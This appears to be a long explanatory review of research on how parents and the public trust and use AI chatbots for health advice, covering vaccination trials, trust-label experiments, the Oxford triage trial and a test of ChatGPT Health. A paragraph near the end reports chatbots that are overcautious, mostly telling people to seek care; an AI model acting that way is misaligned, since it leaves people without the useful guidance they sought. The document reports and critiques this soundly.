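Mothers who find a chatbot helpful don't necessarily feed their children differently. *Generative AI Engagement and Perceived Nutrition-Oriented Feeding Practices Among Urban Indonesian Mothers* (2026) reports that AI use was not independently linked to how well mothers thought they were feeding their toddlers. The link was strongest among mothers who trusted the system and felt its suggestions suited their child and household. The study measured everything at one time, so confident mothers may simply have been more willing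 to trust the AI.

The evidence is firmer for vaccination against human papillomavirus (HPV), which causes cervical cancer, because researchers have randomly assigned parents to use a chatbot. For *Brief Large Language Model–Based Chatbot Conversations and Parental Intentions for HPV Vaccination*, Sehgal, Rai and colleagues (2025) recruited 1,297 parents online in the United States, Canada and Britain whose children had not had the vaccine or might not have had it. Some chatted for at least three minutes with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. The researchers had instructed it to encourage vaccination and told it each parent's main reason for holding back. Others read official leaflets, and a control group got nothing.

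Before the experiment, parents put their likelihood of vaccinating at 27 out of 100 on average. Immediately afterwards, the leaflets had raised it by d = 0.53 compared with the control group and the chatbot in its usual style by d = 0.48, a difference well within the margin of error. A chattier version, which the researchers limited to three sentences a message, raised it by d = 0.33. After 45 days the leaflets still had a modest effect, but neither chatbot had any. No group reported more vaccinations than the control group. The chatbot did no better than the health service leaflets, even though it gave parents personal attention and had each parent's objection in advance.

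By contrast, in *A vaccine chatbot intervention for parents to improve HPV vaccination uptake*, Hou, Wu and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 180 school classes in Shanghai and Anhui Province, China. Parents of girls in half the classes could use a purpose-built vaccine chatbot for two weeks. Of the 1,294 parents offered the chatbot, 7.1% reported that their daughter had received the HPV vaccine or had an appointment, compared with 1.8% of the 1,377 parents who got only the usual local promotion. Most of these were appointments (75 of the 92 in the chatbot group). The researchers did not compare the chatbot with a good leaflet.

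The parents' initial willingness to vaccinate may explain much of the difference. In China, about three-quarters were already willing, and the chatbot did not raise that share, which fell slightly in both groups. These parents often asked practical questions about age limits, cost and where to book. Answering such questions can help willing parents go ahead with vaccination, which is easier than persuading the reluctant parents in the other trial. The Chinese parents also did not use the chatbot in place of a clinician. Over the two weeks, 49% of parents offered the chatbot consulted a health professional about the vaccine, compared with 18% of the others.

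## Telling a doctor's answer from a chatbot's: the NEJM AI study

The Kansas parents read only texts that an expert had checked, but Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), a team led from the MIT Media Lab, showed people AI answers that doctors doubted. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, they gave 300 adults health questions with answers from either a doctor or an AI system. The adults could not tell the two apart, and they rated the doubtful AI answers about as highly as the doctors' answers. The medical journal NEJM AI published the study in 2025 as *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy*.

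The team took 150 questions that members had asked on HealthTap, a website where registered doctors reply, along with a doctor's answer to each. One came from a parent whose three-month-old had a cough but no fever and was eating well. The doctor replied that things were "likely fine" if the baby fed vigorously and was as active as usual, but that he needed an evaluation soon if he fed less or struggled to breathe after the parent had cleared his nose. The team gave all 150 questions to GPT-3, an OpenAI model older than ChatGPT, on its default settings.

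### Which answers counted as inaccurate

Four doctors from Stanford and the University of California, San Francisco answered yes, maybe or no to whether all the information in each AI answer was accurate. "Maybe" meant that the information was debatable or depended heavily on the situation. The team called an answer high-accuracy if no doctor said no and at most two said maybe. By this test, 84 answers (56%) were high-accuracy and 66 (44%) were low-accuracy.

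The low-accuracy group mixes wrong answers with arguable ones, because an answer went into it if three doctors said maybe and the fourth said yes, even though nobody had found an error. The four doctors also knew that they were reading AI text, which seems to have affected their judgement. Six other doctors rated AI and HealthTap answers without knowing who had written which, and found no significant difference in accuracy or completeness. Three of the original four rated the AI answers significantly lower on both. So some of the 66 answers may have been no worse than an ordinary HealthTap reply. The team didn't sort the HealthTap replies by accuracy, so a doctor's answer in this study isn't necessarily a right one.

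From this material the team picked 30 doctors' answers, 30 high-accuracy AI answers and 30 low-accuracy ones. It recruited three groups of 100 people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and each person read ten questions with one answer each. The first group guessed who had written each answer. The second rated the answers without being told who wrote them, and the third rated them with a source label. Only 8 of the 294 people in the final analysis were 65 or older, so the study provides little evidence about older adults.

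### Guessing the author

People guessed the author correctly for 50% of the doctors' answers, 53% of the high-accuracy AI answers and 50% of the low-accuracy ones, which is about what they would have achieved by chance. Each figure comes from roughly 300 guesses and has a margin of error of about 6 points, so the team would probably have detected an accuracy of even 60%. People's confidence averaged a little under 4 out of 5 when they were right and about the same when they were wrong, so feeling sure that a doctor wrote an answer is very weak evidence that one did.

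It may be somewhat easier to tell the two apart now than it was in the study. The AI answers averaged 40 to 44 words and the doctors' answers 47, so length did not help readers distinguish them. Today's chatbots usually write longer, tidier replies, and people who use them every day may recognise the style. But anyone can ask a chatbot for two plain sentences, which would show little of that style.

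### Doubtful answers, good ratings

The second group, 96 people after exclusions, gave these average ratings. All but the first are on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Rating | Doctor's answer | High-accuracy AI | Low-accuracy AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Called the answer valid | 81% | 95% | 87% |
| Trustworthy | 3.85 | 4.26 | 4.06 |
| Complete and satisfactory | 3.55 | 4.03 | 3.77 |
| Would follow the advice | 3.68 | 4.00 | 3.85 |
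| Would look for more information | 3.94 | 3.65 | 3.88 |
| Would seek medical attention | 3.42 | 3.56 | 3.66 |

The high-accuracy AI answers scored significantly higher than the doctors' answers for validity, trust and completeness. The three ratings of what people would do next did not differ significantly. The paper's title is based on the results for the low-accuracy AI answers, in the right-hand column. People accepted 87% of these answers as valid and trusted them no less than the doctors' answers.

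On trust, the low-accuracy AI answers scored 0.21 above the doctors' answers and 0.20 below the high-accuracy AI answers. Neither gap was significant, so if the first counts as "about the same", the second does too. But 96 people are too few to detect gaps of this size reliably, so these results don't establish whether readers noticed a difference in quality. Readers may have sensed a little of what the four doctors saw, though not enough to protect them from inaccurate advice.

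The willingness ratings need more care than the others, because the team asked people to imagine asking their own doctor the question. A score of 3.85 for following low-accuracy advice therefore describes what people think they would do if their doctor had given it, not their willingness to follow a chatbot. The participants also didn't have the symptoms or have to decide whether to drive to a hospital.

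The doctors' side of the comparison was also weak. HealthTap doctors were typing short replies to strangers, and one reply, on taping fingers to prevent football injuries, has several misspellings and runs its instructions together. People said they understood the AI answers better (4.58 and 4.48, against 3.97 for the doctors), so clearer writing may explain some of the extra trust. Unlike a doctor sending a single typed reply, a family's own doctor can ask questions, such as what the child has drunk today.

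GPT-3's 44% is now only of historical interest because newer models are far more capable. Shekar and colleagues argue that their findings about readers still apply, since newer models can also give false information fluently. That seems right, within limits. A better model gives a family fewer bad answers, but nothing in the study suggests that readers would find the remaining ones easier to spot.

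Later retellings have overstated the result. *The trust in AI-generated health advice (TAIGHA) scale and short version (TAIGHA-S)*, a 2026 paper introducing a trust questionnaire, says that patients trust AI more than clinicians "even when the AI advice is demonstrably incorrect" and are more inclined to follow it. The participants in the NEJM AI study were not patients. They did not trust the low-accuracy answers significantly more than the doctors' answers, and their willingness to follow the two did not differ significantly.

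### The same advice under another name

Each participant in the third group read at the start that all the answers came from a doctor, from AI, or from a doctor assisted by AI. The researchers chose this label at random, regardless of who had written the answers. High-accuracy AI answers scored 4.55 for trustworthiness under the doctor label and 4.10 under both labels that mentioned AI. The label made no significant difference to trust in low-accuracy AI answers.

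Shekar and colleagues suggest that trust rises only when a good answer comes with a respected source. That is a strong claim to base on about 33 people per label. They tested eight ratings for each of three kinds of answer, and two of the 24 tests were significant, both for trustworthiness. Chance alone would produce about one. The doctor label probably does raise trust, but the idea that it does so only for good answers needs a bigger study.

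Reis, Reis and Kunde (2024), in *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, ran two much larger experiments that varied only the stated author of the medical advice. All participants read the same four exchanges, on giving up smoking, colonoscopy, agoraphobia and acid reflux. ChatGPT had drafted the replies, and a doctor had edited and checked them. Depending on their group, participants read that a doctor, an AI system or the two together had written the replies.

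In the first experiment, 1,050 people of about 60 nationalities rated replies labelled "doctor" as more reliable (d = 0.28) and more empathetic (d = 0.27) than replies labelled "AI". In the second, 1,230 British adults were also less willing to follow advice if they believed AI had been involved (d of at least 0.31). The "doctor and AI" label, the only true one of the three, did no better than "AI" alone. Participants found the replies equally easy to understand under every label.

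These effects are small, and they are probably smaller in daily life. Reis and colleagues excluded 137 people from the second experiment because they misidentified the stated author at the end, but families who overlook a label still read the advice. The one measure that came close to an action also showed no aversion to AI. In the "AI" group, 18.5% saved a link to the supposed advice service, compared with 19.3% of the "doctor" group.

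An AI label can also lower people's opinion of a doctor. In *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence* (2025), 1,276 adults rated doctors as less competent, less trustworthy and less empathetic when the doctor's description mentioned AI, even if the doctor used it only for administration. Willingness to book an appointment fell from 3.61 to between 3.15 and 3.32.

### A human nurse, an AI nurse and ChatGPT

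A label can also present a machine as an expert. In *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg (2026) tested whether such a label works. They preregistered the experiment, publishing their predictions and analysis plan before collecting data. In July 2025, 1,502 American adults read conversations in which a fictional patient got advice from "Nurse Dobson", a licensed nurse on an online portal, from an "AI nurse" trained on medical data, or from ChatGPT. The advice was the same for all three sources.

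Participants rated the credibility of the human nurse's advice at 3.53 on average on a five-point scale, compared with 3.13 for the AI nurse's and 3.21 for ChatGPT's. The human nurse scored significantly higher than either machine, and the two machines did not differ significantly. Calling the system a nurse and describing its medical training therefore did not make its advice more credible than a general-purpose chatbot's. This may be because each participant saw only one source and could not compare it with the others. People may also already think ChatGPT is competent in most subjects.

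The content of the advice mattered about as much as its source. Some participants read accurate advice that matched common expectations, such as going straight to emergency care with chest discomfort. Others read accurate but surprising advice, such as treating acid reflux because the patient's circumstances made a heart attack unlikely. The expected advice scored 3.46 and the surprising advice 3.12. The gap was 0.48 in the chest-pain scenario and 0.20 in a low-risk scenario about cholesterol and diet. Participants' judgments of whether the patient should take the advice depended more on whether it was surprising than on who gave it.

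So people marked down correct advice because it surprised them, and they did so most where a mistake would be most serious. A father who thinks his daughter is teething is likely to find "it's a tooth" more credible than "she needs a doctor tonight", whichever adviser gives each answer. That is an extrapolation, because Landrum and colleagues did not test any wrong advice. Landrum said in an interview for Dolan (2026), *People trust human nurses more than AI*, that the team studied how people evaluate advice, not whether they can tell when it is right.

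The more participants doubted the need for doctors and trusted themselves to manage their own health, the more competent they thought the AI nurse, though the correlation was weak (0.18). This scepticism was not significantly related to how competent they thought ChatGPT was. If the finding is real, an AI nurse might reach people who avoid clinics, or give them another reason to avoid them. Landrum told Dolan that the finding was exploratory and that the team was checking it in another study.

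### Liking the text and distrusting the label

People preferred the AI answers in the unlabelled comparison, but in the label experiments they gave lower ratings to answers labelled as AI. The findings are compatible because the studies varied different things. Shekar and colleagues' second group compared different texts without knowing who wrote them, while Reis and colleagues kept the text the same and changed its stated author.

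Ruben, Blanch-Hartigan and Hall (2025), in *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) “Empathy”?*, varied both at once. They took 65 medical questions from the online forum Reddit, each with a volunteer physician's reply and a ChatGPT reply. Each of 1,454 Americans read one reply and learned, truly or falsely, that a physician or a chatbot had written it. These are the average trust ratings out of 5:

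| Real author | Readers believed a physician wrote it | Readers believed a chatbot wrote it |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 3.94 | 3.58 |
| Physician | 3.12 | 2.76 |

Labeling a reply as a physician's rather than a chatbot's raised trust by 0.36, whether a physician or ChatGPT wrote it. ChatGPT's replies scored 0.82 higher than physicians' replies under either label. The two effects add up, so ChatGPT's replies labeled as a physician's scored highest. Ratings of empathy and quality followed the same pattern. Even with honest labels, people trusted the chatbot's replies (3.58) more than the physicians' (3.12).

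Research assistants who did not know who had written each reply rated features of the writing. They found more reassurance and collaborative language in ChatGPT's replies and rated the physicians' replies as much more hurried. Ruben and colleagues did not check whether either set of replies was medically correct, and they warn that doctors who answer strangers anonymously on a forum probably write differently to their own patients.

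Cavalier, Goldstein and colleagues (2025), in *Ethics in Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence–Drafted Responses to Electronic Messages*, came closer to ordinary care. They surveyed 1,455 members of a patient advisory committee at Duke University's health system, nearly all of them past or current patients. The survey used invented messages about a prescription refill, a side effect and a scan that might show cancer. Doctors wrote some replies as they normally would, and ChatGPT drafted others, which doctors checked and barely changed. Satisfaction was 0.30 points higher on a five-point scale for the AI drafts than for the doctors' replies. Telling people that AI was the author lowered satisfaction by 0.13 points compared with naming a human, and this drop did not vary significantly with the seriousness of the message.

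When answers were correctly labelled, the chatbot's advantage varied a good deal between studies. It was nearly half a point in Ruben and colleagues' ratings of trust and about 0.17 in Cavalier and colleagues' ratings of satisfaction. In Shekar and colleagues' labelled group, the chatbot had no advantage, with high-accuracy AI answers scoring 4.10 and doctors' answers 4.15. The difference probably depends on how well the chatbot's and doctors' answers were written. None of these comparisons included a clinician whom the reader had known for years, and that relationship may matter more than the prose or the label.

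### When nobody names the author

Outside experiments, replies often have no author label, or people miss it. Cavalier and colleagues found no significant difference between replies that named a human author and replies that named no author, and they suggest that patients assume a human wrote a message unless told otherwise. Ruben and colleagues kept only readers who could name the stated author and summarise the question, which left 978 people who had read "physician" and 476 who had read "chatbot". If the groups started out equal, many readers of the chatbot label overlooked it or forgot it within minutes.

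Search engines are probably the most common source of this confusion. In KFF's winter poll, about twice as many adults had used a search engine for health questions as had used a chatbot. *Google's AI overviews reinforce some conspiracy theories* (Kasianenko, Nagappa and Gardam, 2026) reports that Google users now often first see an AI-written text that blends material from several web pages. A mother who searches for "toddler fever 39.2" and reads the top paragraph may tell her husband that she looked it up on a hospital's website, and tell a pollster that she has never asked AI about health.

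The links beside the summary make it look like a report of what those websites contain. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) is an audit of when these summaries appear, how good their sources are and whether their claims match those sources. Petrova (2026), in *Over 10 percent of factual claims in Google's AI search summaries*, reports that about one claim in nine lacked support in the cited source. If such claims were spread evenly, a summary with five claims would have a 45% chance of containing at least one. An unsupported claim can still be true, and the figure is not specific to health. But a parent who trusts a claim because the summary cites a children's hospital will sometimes be wrong that the hospital's page supports it.

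Courts have begun to decide who is liable for AI-generated text. In June 2026, Bonk (2026) reported in *German court holds Google liable for false AI Overview answers* that a court had found Google responsible for summaries that falsely linked two local publishers to scams. Google objected to the judgment, according to So (2026) in *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling*. The case concerned harm to the publishers, and the ruling does not help readers recognize, as they read, that no doctor wrote the text.

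People can mistake chatbots that look like professionals for humans. *Generative AI as Third Agent* describes a patient's disappointment at learning that she had been corresponding with a chatbot. Some laws now forbid chatbots to pose as clinicians, but people can misunderstand even when no one lies to them. Five caregivers, for example, thought a human was writing the Japanese sleep app's advice. The label "AI nurse" can also mislead readers who overlook the word "AI".

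A relative who passes on a chatbot's answer as her own, as the grandmother may have done, also removes the label. The father will weigh it as her advice, with whatever trust or irritation that brings. The label experiments used doctors, nurses and machines, so we can only guess how much credibility a chatbot's answer gains or loses when it comes from a relative.

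## Deciding what to do about symptoms: the Oxford trial

Blind ratings show how people judge an answer that somebody else obtained for them, but a parent with a sick child also has to describe the symptoms, make sense of the reply and choose what to do. A team led from the University of Oxford tested these steps together in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026). The team gave British adults a written account of an illness and asked what they would do about it, with or without a chatbot's help. People with a chatbot chose the right level of care about as often as people without one, and were worse at naming what might be wrong.

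### Ten illnesses and two questions

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about conditions ranging from a common cold to bleeding on the brain, and revised them until they agreed on the right response to each. Four other doctors, who didn't know those responses, listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms, including the dangerous ones, and the team merged their lists. Each scenario addressed the reader as "you" and mixed the symptoms with details about work, habits and medical history that might or might not matter.

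The team recruited 1,298 adults through Prolific between August and October 2024 and randomly assigned them to four groups. Three groups each used a different chatbot: GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 or Cohere's Command R+, which searches the internet before it replies. The control group could use whatever they would normally use at home, and most used a search engine or went straight to a website they trusted, usually the National Health Service's. Participants worked through up to two scenarios each, which gave 600 responses per group.

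For each scenario, participants chose which of five services they needed (self-care, a routine GP appointment, urgent primary care, accident and emergency, or an ambulance) and were asked to name every medical condition that had influenced their choice. A level of care counted as right only if it matched the doctors' choice. The naming question was more lenient, because one match with the merged list was enough.

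When the researchers gave the chatbots the full scenarios directly, the chatbots named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right level of care in 56.3%. Participants using the same chatbots named a relevant condition in at most 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in at most 44.2%. The comparison on naming conditions somewhat favors the chatbots, because participants named only 1.33 conditions on average and a longer list is more likely to include a relevant one.

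In the control group, 47% of people named a relevant condition, according to heise's *ChatGPT as a doctor replacement*, a German news report on the trial. Bean and colleagues compare the groups by odds, the number of people who succeed for each person who fails. The control group's odds were about 0.89 (47 to 53) and the chatbot users' were about 0.50, so the control group's were 1.76 times as high. Odds of 0.50 mean that roughly 33% of chatbot users succeeded, so the control group's success rate was not 76% higher. The control group was also more likely to name one of the dangerous conditions.

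The groups did not differ significantly in choosing the level of care. About 43% of all responses were right, compared with the 20% expected from guessing. With 600 responses in each group, the trial could have missed a true difference of 5 percentage points in either direction. On their institute's website, Bean and colleagues conclude that people "are better off using online searches or their own judgment". The trial supports that for naming conditions but not for choosing care. Choosing care matters more to a family, since the father of the feverish toddler can decide whether to ring a doctor tonight without knowing that the cause is an ear infection.

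All four groups tended to underestimate how urgent the illness was. GPT-4o users leaned slightly towards more urgent care than the control group, but the difference was too small to be reliable. So there was little sign that chatbots either frightened people into going to hospital or got them there when it was necessary.

### Where the information went missing

The researchers searched every conversation for conditions the chatbot had mentioned, to check whether any were relevant.

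| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot named a relevant condition when given the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Chatbot mentioned one in conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant named one at the end | 34.5% at most | 34.5% at most | 34.5% at most |

Averaged over the three chatbots, accuracy fell by roughly 26 percentage points between the full scenario and the conversation, and by another 35 between the conversation and the participant's answer.

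Part of the first loss came from participants leaving out information. The team read 30 conversations, one for each pairing of chatbot and scenario. In 16, the opening message gave only part of the information the chatbot needed. In 7 of those 16, the participant mentioned more symptoms later, sometimes because the chatbot asked. One participant with the gallstones scenario complained of stomach pains but didn't say where they were or how often they came, and Command R+ suggested indigestion. With only 30 conversations, the true share of incomplete opening messages could be anywhere from about a third to 70%.

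*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) uses the term "preformulation gap" for the difference between what a patient says and what an adviser needs to know. Doctors close this gap by taking a history. The paper cites a classic study of 80 new outpatients in which doctors' diagnoses from the referral letter and history matched the final diagnosis in 66 cases. Those patients didn't have to know which symptoms mattered, because the doctor asked. Most of the Oxford participants had no medical training and had to work out which symptoms mattered on their own.

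The chatbots also made mistakes. In two of the 30 conversations, the chatbot began with a correct suggestion but added wrong ones when the participant supplied more detail. In two others, it focused on a marginal term, such as "Saudi Arabia". In one conversation, it gave a British participant part of an American phone number and also recommended the Australian emergency line. Some participants narrowed the conversation by asking closed questions such as "Could this be related to stress?", much as the father might ask whether it is just a tooth.

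The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows*, a reprint of a New York Times story, attributes about half the mistakes to user error. That is a loose reading of the 16 incomplete opening messages, since nearly half of those participants added symptoms later. It also assumes that users are responsible for giving complete information. Bean told the newspaper that this responsibility should not necessarily fall on them, and that chatbots should ask follow-up questions as doctors do.

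### Ignoring good advice

The larger loss came after the chatbot had mentioned a relevant condition. At least half of the participants whose conversation included one did not name any relevant condition at the end. Many of them underrelied on the chatbot, leaving out a correct suggestion it had made.

Participants had a difficult choice, because the chatbots suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation and only 34.0% of those suggestions were correct. Of the conditions participants named, 38.7% were correct. Random picks from the chatbots' suggestions would be correct about 34% of the time, so participants' own judgement added less than 5 percentage points. This agrees with the blind ratings of medical answers, in which readers barely distinguished good AI answers from doubtful ones, although here the good and doubtful suggestions were often in the same reply.

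Suppose a chatbot tells the father that his daughter may be teething, may have a virus or may be getting dehydrated, and dehydration is the correct answer. If he settles on teething because he thought of it first, he has accepted bad advice and ignored good advice from the same reply. Anyone who sees only his decision will probably blame the chatbot for a wrong answer, although it also gave the right one.

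A participant who had copied every condition the chatbot mentioned would have scored about 69% on the naming question, compared with 47% for the control group. Copying everything still isn't advisable, because two-thirds of the copied conditions would have been wrong and the scoring didn't penalise wrong answers. But participants missed right answers by distrusting the chatbot as well as by trusting it when it was wrong. A general warning to be sceptical of chatbots would not have helped the people who dismissed a correct suggestion, and it might have led more people to do the same.

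Copying the chatbots' advice would have been less useful for choosing the level of care. The chatbots got that wrong in more than four cases out of ten even when given the full scenario, so some participants who followed the advice would still have chosen the wrong level of care.

It is hard to say why people dropped the right suggestions. One participant, asked to justify a choice, wrote that "the AI seemed pretty confident", which suggests tone mattered more than content. Another deliberately held back a symptom and later used it to check the chatbot's suggestions. An AFP report in Daily Sabah, *AI chatbots no better than traditional sources for health advice*, describes people who struggled to interpret the options, misunderstood the advice or simply ignored it. These problems have different remedies, and the trial doesn't show how common each one was.

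Participants' opinions of chatbots were a poor guide to how much the chatbots had helped. After the task, people in the GPT-4o group were more likely than the control group to say they would recommend chatbots to family and friends for medical purposes, although they had done worse at naming conditions and no better at choosing care.

### One headache, two conversations

In one scenario, a 20-year-old student gets a sudden, extremely severe headache. He has a subarachnoid haemorrhage (bleeding around the brain) and needs emergency care. Two participants described his symptoms to GPT-4o in similar words and got opposite advice.

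One participant described "a terrible headache", a neck too stiff to look down, and eyes that hurt in the light. GPT-4o suggested a migraine or tension headache and advised rest in a dark, quiet room, fluids, ordinary painkillers, and a visit to a professional if the symptoms persisted or got worse. The other participant described "the worst headache ever", said twice that it had come on suddenly, mentioned the stiff neck and sensitivity to light, and asked what to do. GPT-4o told this participant to seek immediate medical attention because the symptoms could mean meningitis or a brain haemorrhage.

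The obvious difference is the word "suddenly". Bean told the New York Times that "very small words make very big differences". In the scenario, the headache was sudden, so the participant who left this out had been given the fact and presumably didn't realise it mattered. A nurse would very likely have asked how the headache began, but GPT-4o's reply about migraine didn't include a question.

But the omission doesn't fully excuse the chatbot's reply. A terrible headache with a stiff neck and sensitivity to light is worrying however it begins, and GPT-4o treated two of those symptoms as warning signs in the other conversation. Two conversations also can't show that the wording made the difference, because a chatbot can reply differently to the same message. To separate wording from chance, the researchers would have had to send each message many times.

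Someone who got the reassuring reply would have had little reason to doubt it. The advice was calm and sensible for a migraine. It recommended seeing a professional if symptoms got worse, but with this kind of bleeding, waiting until then may be too late.

### Acted illnesses and withdrawn chatbots

Ethan Goh, who leads a research network on AI evaluation at Stanford, objected in the New York Times story that people may talk to a chatbot differently about their own health than about a made-up illness. Bean and colleagues accept that their participants didn't feel the urgency and stress of real symptoms. They chose made-up cases to limit the risk to participants.

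It isn't obvious which way the role-playing biases the results. A man with a real headache knows when it started and can answer any question about it, while an actor can only answer from the script. He also has more reason to concentrate than a participant who received £2.25. But participants had every relevant fact written in front of them. The father has to notice for himself that his daughter has drunk nothing since noon, and remember to mention it. The control group was acting too, so the role-playing probably casts more doubt on the percentages than on the comparison between groups. It would undermine the comparison only if acting hampers people more with a chatbot than with a web search, which is possible because a chatbot may ask questions the script doesn't answer.

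The age of the chatbots is a more serious objection. The researchers collected their data in 2024, and an OpenAI spokesperson told the New York Times that the company had since phased out the version they had tested. The spokesperson said that ChatGPT's current models were significantly better at answering health questions and about six times more likely to ask a follow-up question.

OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) gives more detail about GPT-5.5 Instant, which the company released to free users in May 2026. Doctors wrote replies to typical health conversations, with no time limit and access to the internet but not to AI. Other doctors then compared these with replies from several generations of models, reviewing 3,500 responses in all. They rated GPT-5.5 Instant's replies higher than the doctor-written ones. The model was also less likely than the doctors to miss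 warning signs or to neglect to ask for context. In automated monitoring of real ChatGPT health conversations, the share of replies with a suspected factual problem fell 71% in two months.

These improvements address two of the problems in the Oxford trial: chatbots made errors and didn't ask questions. A chatbot that asked how the headache started would probably have sent both participants to hospital. But doctors rated the replies, and nobody checked what an untrained person would do after reading them. Better medical knowledge alone wouldn't necessarily change what people do. Llama 3 on its own named a relevant condition in 99.2% of cases, which leaves almost no room for improvement, yet its users did no better than users of the other chatbots. Knowledge mattered more for choosing the level of care, where all three chatbots had plenty of room to improve.

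Bean and colleagues also checked whether tests without human participants could have predicted their results. They compared participants' scores with the chatbots' scores on medical exam questions about the same conditions. In several cases a chatbot scored above 80% on the exam questions while its users scored below 20%. The team then replaced the participants with a second chatbot that played the patient. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time and chose the right care 57.3% of the time, both better than real people. Their scores only weakly predicted which scenarios real people would find hard. A company that tests a new model only in these ways could easily miss the kind of failure the trial found.

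Chatbots can also be too cautious. HealthCapital's *Too Cautious for the Healthcare System* reports on a Technical University of Berlin test of ChatGPT models, conducted without lay users. The lead researcher, Marvin Kopka, argues that a chatbot that mostly tells people to seek medical advice does little to help them decide and may increase unnecessary use of health services. A separate test found that ChatGPT Health underrated more than half of the emergencies it was given, so caution about minor complaints does not guarantee caution about serious ones.

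### Trials with newer chatbots and real symptoms

A Google study suggests that a chatbot can recover much of what users leave out if it leads the conversation. In *SymptomAI*, Breda, Yousif and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 13,917 users of the Fitbit health app who had symptoms of their own to one of five versions of a chatbot based on Gemini 2.0 Flash. One version let the user lead, as most consumer chatbots do, and the other four asked about the symptoms before giving a final list of possible causes.

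The team counted a list as accurate if its top five causes included the diagnosis the participant reported receiving from a clinician. The four versions that interviewed the user were on average 27.57% more accurate than the one that did not. Accuracy was similar whether the chatbot worked from the standard questions of a medical history (77.5%) or chose its own (72.1%). Clinicians who read the same conversations and wrote their own lists were less accurate than the chatbot, although they were at a disadvantage because they couldn't ask questions.

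Only 1,228 of the participants reported a diagnosis, so the accuracy figures describe people who saw a clinician and told the researchers what the clinician had said. The study also had no group without AI, and it scored the chatbot's list instead of the user's decision. A user given five possible causes must still pick out the one that matters, which the Oxford participants did badly. Breda and colleagues therefore have good evidence that interviewing users produces better lists, but not that it leads to better decisions.

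People seem willing to answer the questions. In *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025), another Google study, 130 people preferred a chatbot that first asked for context over the ordinary version it was based on, even though getting an answer took several more messages.

Other recent trials began after the patient had already decided to see a clinician, so they didn't test whether a chatbot helps someone make that decision. Hits Radio's *Study says AI chatbots could safely help diagnose patients before GPs* describes 98 patients at a Boston clinic who talked to a chatbot up to five days before their appointment. The chatbot's suggestions included the eventual diagnosis in more than half of cases. Doctors watched every conversation and never had to stop one for safety, but they corrected or added to as many as six, according to Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories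 from 98 real patients* (2026). In *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026), a study Google offered to 5,960 American adults, people who used a chatbot designed for preparing visits more often felt prepared and confident about what to ask than people who used a plain one.

The largest of these experiments on actual care found that a chatbot's advice affects real decisions. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Directional AI Advice*, randomly gave some outpatients at a Chinese hospital access to a chatbot before their appointments, during a month with more than 10,000 visits. The chatbot attached warnings to 88% of its mentions of antibiotics, but recommended diagnostic tests without reservation 94.5% of the time it discussed them. Access lowered the share of patients who received a prescription by 4.6 percentage points, from 87%, and raised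 the share who had a test by 2.7 points, from 23%. Only 17% of those offered the chatbot used it, so the estimated effect on actual users was about five times larger.

These patients evidently took something from the conversation into the consulting room, whereas many Oxford participants left the relevant condition off the answer form even though it had come up in the chat. One reason may be that "be careful with medicines and get tested" is easier to remember than which of three conditions is the dangerous one. Patients also had a doctor to discuss the advice with, and the effects appeared mainly among doctors who described themselves as open to patients' views. Chen and colleagues couldn't tell how many of the missing prescriptions patients had needed. They found no sign of worse health in the short term, but patients with access said they were less inclined to follow the doctor's advice.

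Programs designed for checking symptoms may do better than general-purpose chatbots. *Artificial intelligence (AI)-supported symptom self-assessment* (Cheng, 2026) summarises a study by Cotte and colleagues that tracked patients' intentions and the care they received after using such a program. The patients became less uncertain and used health services more appropriately. Because they had real symptoms, the objection about acting doesn't apply, but the study didn't test the chatbots that most families have on their phones.

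A Chinese trial came closer to repeating the Oxford comparison with newer chatbots. Syfrah (2025), a website that republishes trial registrations, lists a study of 6,360 adults that researchers at Huazhong University of Science and Technology completed in July 2025. Participants read one of 48 short cases and gave a diagnosis and a level of care. They then consulted either the chatbot DeepSeek or a search engine and answered again. Unlike Bean and colleagues, the researchers recorded a first answer, so they can separate overreliance on DeepSeek from mistakes people had already made. The registration, last updated in November 2025, contains no results.

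## Relatives who play down symptoms: the test of ChatGPT Health

The Oxford trial found that people who ask a chatbot about symptoms often leave out facts it needs. They may also include a relative's opinion, such as a grandmother's view that the child is only teething. In February 2026 Nature Medicine published a test of whether such opinions change a chatbot's advice.

The chatbot was ChatGPT Health, a part of ChatGPT that OpenAI launched in January with *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026). People can connect their medical records and fitness apps to it before asking health questions. OpenAI says it is meant to support medical care and is "not intended for diagnosis or treatment".

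### Thirty scenarios, sixteen variants

Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai in New York describe the test in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026). They ran the main part from 9 to 11 January, within days of ChatGPT Health's launch. They wrote 30 scenarios, from a sore throat to an asthma attack, each in two versions. One version gave only symptoms and medical history, and the other added measurements such as blood tests and oxygen levels.

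The team gave the chatbot each of the 60 descriptions in 16 variants, for a total of 960 answers. The variants differed in whether the patient was a man or a woman, whether the patient was Black or white, whether the patient faced an obstacle to getting care, such as a lack of insurance or transport, and whether the message mentioned that family or friends were making light of the symptoms. The team told the chatbot to use only the information in the message and to choose one of four lettered options: monitor at home, see a doctor in the next few weeks, see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, or go to the emergency room now. It had to choose one even if it would normally have asked a question.

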